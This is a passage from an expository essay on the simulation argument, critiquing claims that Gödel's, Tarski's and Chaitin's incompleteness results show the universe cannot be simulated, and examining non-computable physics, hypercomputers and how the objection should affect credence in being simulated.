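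To see why, suppose F proved that some string had a complexity of more than a million bits. A program could search through F's proofs in order, find the first such proof and print its string. The program would have to contain F's axioms and rules, instructions for searching, and the number one million, which takes only 20 bits to write. If these totaled less than a million bits, the program would print a string that F had proved no program that short could print. F could also prove that the program printed the string, so F would be inconsistent. If F's axioms are too long for this, a number larger than a million will work.

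Faizal and his coauthors instead state that any sentence whose complexity exceeds a certain bound is undecidable in F_QG. This is false. Let n be a whole number with billions of random-looking digits. The sentence "n = n" is at least about as complex as n, since anyone who has the sentence can read off the number, but any system with basic arithmetic proves it in one line. Because n can be arbitrarily complex, there is no limit to how complex a provable sentence can be.

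In the companion essay, the authors try to prove their version by counting. They point out that only finitely many proofs exist up to a given length, so sufficiently complex statements cannot have proofs that short. This is correct, but such statements may have longer proofs, and formal systems don't limit the length of proofs.

Faizal, Shabir and Khan (2025), in *Application of Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem to Quantum Gravity*, do state the theorem correctly, and use it in an argument from four cases:

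1. Spacetime and matter are fundamental, and the laws of physics arise from them.
2. The laws and an algorithm exist in a "hyperuranion", a Platonic realm outside spacetime, and generate spacetime and matter.
3. The universe is a simulation.
4. A non-algorithmic understanding in the hyperuranion produces both the laws and the algorithms.

They reject the first case because they hold that spacetime emerges from the laws. They cite Chaitin's theorem to reject both the Platonic algorithm and the simulation, because in each the universe is the computed consequence of a formal system. The only remaining case is non-algorithmic understanding, and they use the Lucas–Penrose argument to conclude that it cannot be simulated.

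The list of cases is incomplete, since a law of nature could be non-computable without involving understanding. The appeal to Chaitin's theorem also fails, because a computer can produce a string even if a formal system cannot prove how complex the string is. A very short program that counts through all strings in order (0, 1, 00, 01 and so on) will eventually print each one, however complex.

Their example from physics contains the same mistake. They imagine that tiny quantum fluctuations of spacetime leave a trace in a gravitational wave, a ripple in spacetime that detectors can measure. They suppose that the recorded signal has a complexity of 10⁷ bits and that c for the theory of quantum gravity is 10⁶ bits. They conclude that the theory would fall nine million bits short of describing the signal fully. But by definition, some program of 10⁷ bits, or 1.25 megabytes, can print a signal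 of that complexity. The theory would only be unable to prove that no shorter program could print it.

A black hole's entropy is proportional to its surface area and therefore finite, which physicists usually take to mean that the black hole has a finite number of possible microscopic states. A computer with enough memory could store a description of any one of them.

### The truth predicate

The first condition on the truth predicate T allows it to certify only sentences that hold in every model of F_QG. F_QG uses a first-order language, in which "for all" ranges over objects but not over sets of objects. Gödel's completeness theorem, which is separate from his incompleteness theorems, shows that a system in such a language proves every sentence that holds in all its models. T could therefore certify only what F_QG already proves, which contradicts the paper's claim that T certifies every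 Gödel sentence of F_QG.

They could repair the definition by requiring only that a certified sentence be true of the intended objects, such as the ordinary whole numbers. A suitable T would then exist as a mathematical object, because the truths of arithmetic form a well-defined set even though no program can list them. But the truths about the Game of Life also form a well-defined set that no program can list, and a laptop can still run the game because its rules never refer to that set.

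The argument therefore depends on the claim that T is realised in nature. Physicists accept that curved geometry is realised in nature because it appears in equations that correctly predict, for example, how the Sun bends starlight. Nobody has written down an equation of motion that contains T. If the universe did depend on something that no algorithm could reproduce, it would follow immediately, without the theorems of Gödel, Tarski and Chaitin, that no algorithm could reproduce the universe. The theorems do not lead to that conclusion without this assumption, so the argument is in effect circular.

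Khan (2026) defends the argument in *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, calling it "a genuinely important contribution". He praises it for applying many separate undecidability results to the question of what a theory of everything could be, and for treating the theorems as clues to something missing from the algorithmic picture, not merely as obstacles. Khan declares no conflict of interest, but he co-wrote the paper on Chaitin's theorem and other earlier papers with Faizal and Shabir, and the authors thank him in the article he defends.

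Part of this praise is fair. If the final theory of physics can express arithmetic, physicists will not be able to derive every truth about its consequences from a fixed list of axioms. Khan also urges the authors to say explicitly that non-algorithmic understanding belongs to nature itself, and that human minds are only a local instance of it. He suggests that something like consciousness, in a Platonic realm, generates the physical world. This clarifies what the authors would be assuming about T, but gives no independent reason to believe that assumption.

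### What a non-computable law would look like

To fill the gap, someone would have to find a law of nature under which physical evolution is itself non-computable. Redden describes this as a universe that has to resolve an undecidable problem to get from one state to the next.

The nearest known example comes from the wave equation, which describes how sound and light spread:

∂²u/∂t² = ∇²u

Here u is the height of the wave at a given place and time, in units that make its speed 1. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found a computable starting wave in three dimensions that evolves, under this equation, into a non-computable one. If the wave starts at rest with heights f, its height at point x and time t is the average, over all points y at distance t from x, of

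f(y) + (y − x) · ∇f(y)

The second term contains ∇f, the slope of the starting wave. A function can be computable when its slope is not, because very fine wrinkles may be too shallow to affect the height much but steep enough to affect the slope. Pour-El and Richards chose a starting wave of this kind. As the wave spreads, its non-computable slopes contribute to the later heights and make them non-computable too.

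Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong showed in 2002 that this result depends on what information the computer receives at the start. If it receives approximations to the slopes as well as to the heights, it can compute the later heights to any accuracy. The equation therefore only transfers non-computable information from the slopes of the starting wave to the later heights. Simulators choose the starting state of their world, so they could choose one with computable slopes.

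In 1986, Robert Geroch and James Hartle gave an example from quantum gravity itself. In one approach to quantum gravity, physicists calculate a prediction by adding up contributions from all possible shapes of spacetime. Geroch and Hartle considered a sum that would require determining whether two four-dimensional shapes are really the same, which no algorithm can do in every case. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues list this example among the early undecidability results in physics and note that the predicted value would be non-computable.

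A confirmed theory with non-computable predictions would be far better evidence for the objection than the incompleteness of F_QG. But Geroch and Hartle recognised that the mathematics of quantum gravity was not developed enough to define their sum completely. In the paper on Chaitin's theorem, Faizal and colleagues accept that virtually all verified predictions of physics come from calculations a Turing machine could do.

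## If minds or physics were not computable, could we still be in a simulation?

No confirmed law of physics is non-computable. If physicists found one, or if Penrose turned out to be right about the brain, the first premise of the objection would be true. But the objection also requires that a simulation containing us would have to reproduce the non-computable process, and that no simulator can compute more than a Turing machine can. If either of these premises were false, we could still be in a simulation.

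### What follows if physics is computable

In *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (2024), Wolpert proves two theorems that show what the objector has to deny. He treats a universe as a computer plus its environment, which change together in discrete steps. The physical Church–Turing thesis holds for such a universe if a Turing machine could compute the universe's state at any later time from its starting state. Wolpert's reverse thesis holds if the universe can contain a computer that runs any program.

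The first theorem is that if the reverse thesis holds in one universe and the physical Church–Turing thesis holds in another, the first universe can simulate the second. This is because some Turing machine computes the second universe's history, and a computer in the first universe can run any Turing machine. The two universes may have different laws of physics.

The second theorem is that a universe for which both theses hold (the reverse one in a slightly stronger form) can simulate itself, including the computer that runs the simulation. Wolpert's proof uses a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which shows how to write a program that uses its own complete text. This avoids an endless regress in which the computer simulates itself simulating itself, and so on. To calculate the state of the universe one hour after the program starts, the program reads in the state of everything outside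 the computer, adds its own text as the computer's starting state, and calculates forward. It can finish after the hour is up, when the computer has already passed through the state being calculated. In principle, then, people in such a universe could be simulations running on their own computer.

An objector must reject Wolpert's assumption that the physical Church–Turing thesis holds for the universe being simulated. Wolpert allows "universe" to mean a simplified description of one region, so the objection works only if the thesis fails for the part of the world we live in, at the level of detail that matters to us. A non-computable process inside a distant black hole might not be enough.

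Rejecting the assumption that our universe is computable does not prove that we are not simulated, because Wolpert's theorem gives a sufficient condition for simulation, not a necessary one. Without computability, Wolpert writes, there is "no guarantee" that a civilisation elsewhere could be simulating us. He also leaves out universes whose computers can do more than a Turing machine, so his theorems do not apply to simulators with hypercomputers.

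### Simulators with hypercomputers

In *On whether we're living in a simulation* (2024), Aaronson doubts that physics is non-computable, but asks why, if it were, a larger universe with non-computable physics of its own could not be simulating ours. In a slightly earlier post, *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?*, he argues that whether a Turing machine could simulate our physics has almost no bearing on whether anyone is simulating it. Computable laws do not need anyone to compute them, just as curved space-time does not need a larger flat space to curve in. If the laws were non-computable, we would learn what kind of machine could run our world, but not whether such a machine exists.

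An objector could insist that only a digital computer counts as running a simulation. The third premise would then be true by definition, but the conclusion would be much weaker. We could still be living in a world that someone built inside another kind of machine.

A commenter on Aaronson's earlier post, zyezek, raised a better objection. A universal Turing machine can run every Turing machine's program, but hypercomputers might have no universal machine, in which case nothing could simulate a world that contained them. This worry is only partly justified for oracle machines. For any particular oracle, such as one that solves the halting problem, a universal machine can run every program that uses that oracle. But there is no strongest oracle, so a given civilisation's hypercomputer might be too weak to simulate our physics.

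If Penrose is right, the simulators might not need anything very exotic. Brains, which grow out of ordinary matter, would already be using non-computable physics. Engineers in a universe with the same physics might learn to build devices that used it too, and attach them to digital computers.

If minds or physics were not computable, we could still be in a simulation run on a hypercomputer, but we would lose much of the reason for believing it. Bostrom's forecast of many simulations relies on estimates of what digital computers could do under the physics we know. Nobody can make a similar estimate for hypercomputers, because nobody knows whether one could be built or how many minds it could run.

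Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, answers the related worry that if we are simulated, our evidence about computers may not apply to the world outside the simulation. He replies that if we are in a simulation, the third of his possibilities is true. If we are not, we can take our evidence at face value, and it suggests that mature civilisations could run vast numbers of simulations. The second half of this reply fails if minds need a hypercomputer, because evidence about digital computers would not then show that anyone could simulate a mind.

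Chalmers's *Online Appendices for Reality+* give a different reply to the same worry. If our world can support simulations, then so can any world that contains ours. This is correct, but it assumes that our world can support simulations of people, which proponents of the objection dispute.

### Faking a non-computable world

The second premise is also doubtful when the non-computable process lies outside the mind. Bostrom points out that a simulation has to include only enough to look real to the people inside it. The simulators can leave out very small or distant things until someone looks at them, and they can falsify the readings of scientific instruments. If someone notices an inconsistency, the simulators can edit that person's memory or rerun the simulation from a saved state. So even if Faizal and colleagues were right that no algorithm could reproduce the full structure of our universe,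 an algorithm might still reproduce everything we ever observe.

Suppose explorers in a simulated world find a box with a keyboard and two lamps. When someone types in a program, the green lamp lights if the program will halt, and the red lamp lights if it will run forever. A box that was always right would be a hypercomputer. Could simulators who have only digital computers put such a box in the simulation?

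The inhabitants can confirm a correct green answer by running the program until it stops, though this may take a very long time. Running the program for any finite time cannot confirm a red answer. They can prove that some programs never stop, but no consistent formal system can prove this for every program that runs forever.

Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil (2007), in *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?*, suggest testing such a box on programs whose behaviour is already known. One wrong answer would show that the box was not a perfect hypercomputer. Right answers on every test would be impressive, particularly if the box answered hard questions as quickly as easy ones, but infinitely many programs would remain untested.

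The simulators can therefore light the red lamp for every program that they have not seen stop. If the inhabitants later run one of these programs until it stops, or prove that it must stop, the simulators go back to a saved state and light the green lamp instead. Ten questions have only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible patterns of answers. The inhabitants can never refute the correct pattern, so the simulators will eventually reach one that nobody refutes for as long as the simulation lasts. Some of the red answers may be wrong, but nobody inside will ever find out. The simulators can do all this with a digital computer.

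The same reasoning applies to any other observation. Every finite record, even a list of all the instrument readings in the history of science, is the output of some program, because a program can contain the record and print it. In *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation* (2006), the logician Martin Davis applied this to an imagined unveiling of the first hypercomputer. Its engineers guarantee that it will print a non-computable sequence of numbers, but the audience only ever sees finitely many of them, and any finite list is the beginning of both computable and non-computable sequences. Because observations yield only finite data, they could never prove on their own that hypercomputation occurs in nature, which is what Redden asks objectors to demonstrate.

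Even if a suitable program exists, the simulators might not be able to find it. Suppose they need to know which of a thousand programs halt. A program could give all thousand correct answers if it contained the number of programs on the list that halt. It would run them all side by side until that many had stopped, and the rest would run forever. That number is between 0 and 1,000, but no general method can find it for every such list. The simulators might therefore be unable to build a box that is always right, though they could still build one that nobody inside the simulation ever caught in a mistake.

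Scientists rarely ask for proof in this sense. The mathematician Timothy Chow discussed the difficulty of verifying a hypercomputer in *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, on a mailing list in 2004. Someone on the list replied that quantum physics also rests on finitely many experiments, and that a well-tested physical theory could give people just as much reason to trust a hypercomputer. This is a fair point about what the inhabitants could reasonably believe about their laws of nature, but it is less effective against the simulation hypothesis, since a successful fake would pass the same tests. Finding a hypercomputer would still be some evidence against being in a simulation, because simulators who wanted a copy of their history that took little computation would have little reason to include something so troublesome.

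### Experience cannot be faked in the same way

The simulators can fake an instrument reading because they only need to get its effect on the reader right. But if experience itself needs a non-computable process, a person simulated on a digital computer has no experiences, so there is nobody to deceive and editing her memories would not help. Anyone who knew that experience had this requirement could infer from being conscious that no digital computer was running them. Bostrom's bland indifference principle would not apply to them.

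Even if our minds were not computable, we might live in a simulated world. *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (Chalmers 2005) describes a biological brain in a vat, connected to a computer that simulates its surroundings. The computer sends the brain the signals that its eyes, ears and skin would normally send, and the brain's own signals move a simulated body. Other people in that world could be brains connected to the same computer. The brain supplies whatever experience requires, so the computer has to supply only the surroundings, which it can fake. Bostrom's argument concerns a different hypothesis, in which the computer also runs our minds.

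If simulated people needed biological brains, this would also undermine Bostrom's estimate of how many there could be. On his figures, a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating all of human history would take at most 10³⁶, so the computer could run at least a million complete histories every second. With biological brains, a single history would require roughly 100 billion of them, each kept alive for a lifetime. Godfrey-Smith (2023), who doubts the simulation hypothesis, argues that large numbers are feasible only if the people are "just software". Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, is more sympathetic to the hypothesis but agrees that software people would probably be easier to make in large numbers.

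In the earlier example, 99% of people were simulated because each interested civilisation ran a million histories. If each could run only one history with biological brains, the product f_P × f_I × N would fall from 100 to 0.0001, and about 0.01% of people would live in simulated worlds.

Summers and Arvan (2021), in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, doubt that mature civilisations would want to do even this much. They argue from panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a fundamental feature of the physical world, rather than from non-computability, but they also conclude that brains in vats may be the only way to live in a simulation. They argue that people who choose a virtual life would prefer adventure to a life of routine, illness and bereavement, and that a civilisation that had survived long enough to mature would be unlikely to force such lives on others. These are guesses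 about the motives of people very unlike us, so the resources the brains would need are a stronger reason to expect few of them.

### The three possibilities

If nobody can simulate a mind, mature civilisations run no simulations with conscious inhabitants. If only such simulations count, then Bostrom's second possibility is true, namely that almost no mature civilisations run many simulations of their past. His conclusion that at least one of the three possibilities holds is therefore also true.

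All three possibilities could be false if the second concerns only how many mature civilisations are interested in running simulations, as f_I does, because interested civilisations might be unable to run them. But Bostrom words the second possibility in terms of the simulations that civilisations actually run, so it can be true whether they are unwilling or unable to run them.

Chalmers prefers to list the impossibility of conscious simulations separately, because he thinks substrate-independence is too disputed to assume. In his version, we should be highly confident that one of three things is true: we are simulated, simulated people like us are impossible, or they are possible but few unsimulated civilisations will create them. The non-computability objection is compatible with this version and is a reason to favour the second possibility over the first.

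### How much should the objection lower our credence?

Let p be the probability that experience needs a non-computable process, and let q be the probability that simulators could supply the process if experience did need it. They might do so with a hypercomputer, or with devices that used the same physics as brains. The probability that experience needs the process and simulators cannot supply it is p(1 − q). In that case we are not simulated minds, so our credence that we are simulated minds can be at most

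1 − p(1 − q)

For example, if p = 0.2 and q = 0.25, the limit is 1 − 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.85. This is only an upper limit, since we might be unsimulated for other reasons, such as a lack of interest among mature civilisations. Bostrom's roughly even spread over the three possibilities suggests a credence of one third in the simulation hypothesis if simulating minds were certainly possible. For someone who kept that credence in every case where simulators could produce minds, the overall credence would fall to 0.85 × 1/3, or about 0.28.

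The objection makes a large difference only if p is high and q is low. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the limit falls to 0.19. Even someone who doubts that computers could be conscious may not be able to dismiss the hypothesis entirely. In his reply to Godfrey-Smith, Chalmers considers such a person, who gives only a 10% chance that conscious, humanlike simulations are possible and, independently, a 10% chance that civilisations would create many of them. That person should still give a 1% chance that most humanlike beings are simulated.
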